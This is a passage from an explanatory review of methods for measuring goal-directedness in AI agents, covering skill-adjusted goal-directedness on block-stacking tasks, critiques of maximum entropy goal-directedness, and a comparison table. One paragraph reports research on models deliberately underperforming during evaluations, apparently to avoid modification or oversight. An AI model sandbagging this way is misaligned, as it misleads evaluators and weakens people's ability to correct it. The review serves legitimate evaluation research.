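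Both results assume the observer knows the agent's exact policy. An observer who sees only individual choices must estimate each switching point from a limited number of choices, and Levine lists the number of experiments needed as an open problem.

### Separating skill from its use

A clumsy agent that tries hard can have as much regret as a skilled one that doesn't bother. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare an agent with what it could achieve by making full use of its own skills. They use "goal-directedness" for an agent's tendency to use its capabilities towards a given goal, and define it as

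$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{best performance given its skills} - \text{random performance}}.$$

An agent scores 1 if it makes full use of its skills, even if it does the task badly, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

The tasks involve stacking blocks in a simulated world described in text. In the information-gathering task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model's measurements of them have an error of about 10%. It can repeat a measurement any number of times and is told in the instructions that this helps.

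To find out how well a model can measure, Everitt and colleagues also ask it to estimate the height of a single block, with no other task. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of this size and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. With three blocks, two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 16.25 cm. Suppose that a model's measuring skill would let it average 16 cm, but its towers average 15.5 cm. Its GD is then $0.5/1 = 0.5$. (The last two heights are invented.)

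In another task, the model knows the heights of the blocks and has to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. A third task also requires it to build the towers. To test the model's persistence, Everitt and colleagues add a 20% chance that an action is replaced by a random one and a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia appears. The last task combines all these demands. For each task, they test the skills separately, such as thinking of possible arrangements or judging how tall the towers would be.

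They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since replaced all eight. Each model did each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most weren't fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall somewhat short in the information-gathering and combined tasks, but a full score is within the margin of error. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the task. Telling them to try harder helped only somewhat.

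The method assumes that models do their best in the tests of separate skills. A model that measured carelessly there too would appear less skilled than it is, and its GD would be too high. Everitt and colleagues also excluded the occasional runs that smaller models failed to finish. If some of those models had in effect given up, their scores are too high as well.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) supports taking the first problem seriously, citing research on models that underperform during evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. It also argues that task success becomes weaker evidence of a system's goals as systems grow more capable, because a system with other goals may find it useful to behave well. The paper therefore evaluates models' internal representations as well as their behaviour.

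### Does the goal depend on the observer?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that none of these measures can be objective, because a score describes only how well a system fits the formal model the observer chose. Some of its arguments are specifically about MEG. In one example, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so optimal behaviour looks the same as random behaviour. The paper suggests that whether this mouse is goal-directed depends on how we formalise its situation.

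The definition of MEG does give an answer, however. Every policy has the same expected utility, so the most random policy is a coin toss, and the mouse scores 0 whatever it does. The paper argues, about a similar case, that 0 is then also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviour equally goal-directed. But a score of 0 means only that the behaviour provides no evidence about the goal, which seems right if nothing the mouse does affects its expected utility.

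In another example, two mice move at the same time, each after observing the other's move. This puts a cycle in the causal graph, and the paper argues that measuring goal-directedness becomes intractable once agents influence each other. But two agents can't each wait for the other to move first. If they react to each other over several steps, the graph has no cycle. Finding the equilibrium of a large game can still be intractable, but an observer can test one mouse without finding it, by holding the other mouse's behaviour fixed, as in matching pennies.

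The paper is also sceptical about looking for goals inside a system. It describes training up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then training a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. The paper concludes that goals are not directly encoded, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. That conclusion seems too strong. Renumbering the neurons in a layer changes the list of weights but not what the network does, so raw weights are an unpromising place to look. Methods that examine what a network computes on particular inputs might still work.

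The paper's point that one can describe a mouse's goal more or less narrowly is harder to answer. The CliffWorld results show that this is a practical problem, since the utility that best predicted the agent's behaviour was narrower than the reward it was optimising. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure depends on the chosen variables, but this doesn't make it subjective. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the ground or to another train, but once we have decided, it has a correct value. Similarly, two observers who agree on the utility, the variables and the conditions should calculate the same MEG, although they can't identify one true goal without making these choices.

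According to the paper, the measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where they fit. Its preferred simulations don't require anyone to assign a goal, but someone still has to decide which outcomes to watch for. The paper also notes that people will change how they use AI agents, so current simulations may not match future conditions.

### What each method requires

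| Method | What it assumes | What data it needs | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MacDermott and colleagues) | A utility or a set of candidates; mistakes that follow the logit rule | The agent's policy or full runs, and the ability to try other policies in the same environment | How much better the goal predicts behaviour than a uniform guess, but not whether the agent seeks or avoids it |
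| Agents against devices (Orseau and colleagues) | Prior probabilities for goals and mechanical rules; mostly optimal choices with occasional random ones | A record of behaviour in a known environment | The probability that the system is an agent rather than a device |
| Bounds on the preference gap (Bellot and colleagues) | A known or closely related utility; accurate or nearly accurate beliefs; optimal choice or a known tolerance | How often each outcome follows each action in familiar conditions | Which actions the agent won't choose in new conditions, if any |
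| Recovering a causal model (Richens and Everitt) | A known utility; low regret under every intervention; decisions that don't change the environment | The agent's policy under a large family of interventions that it knows about | An approximate causal model of what affects the utility, with an error that grows with regret |
| Skill-adjusted goal-directedness (Everitt and colleagues) | A task that divides into separate skills; full effort when testing each skill | Performance on the whole task and on each skill separately | How much of its skill the agent uses towards the given goal |
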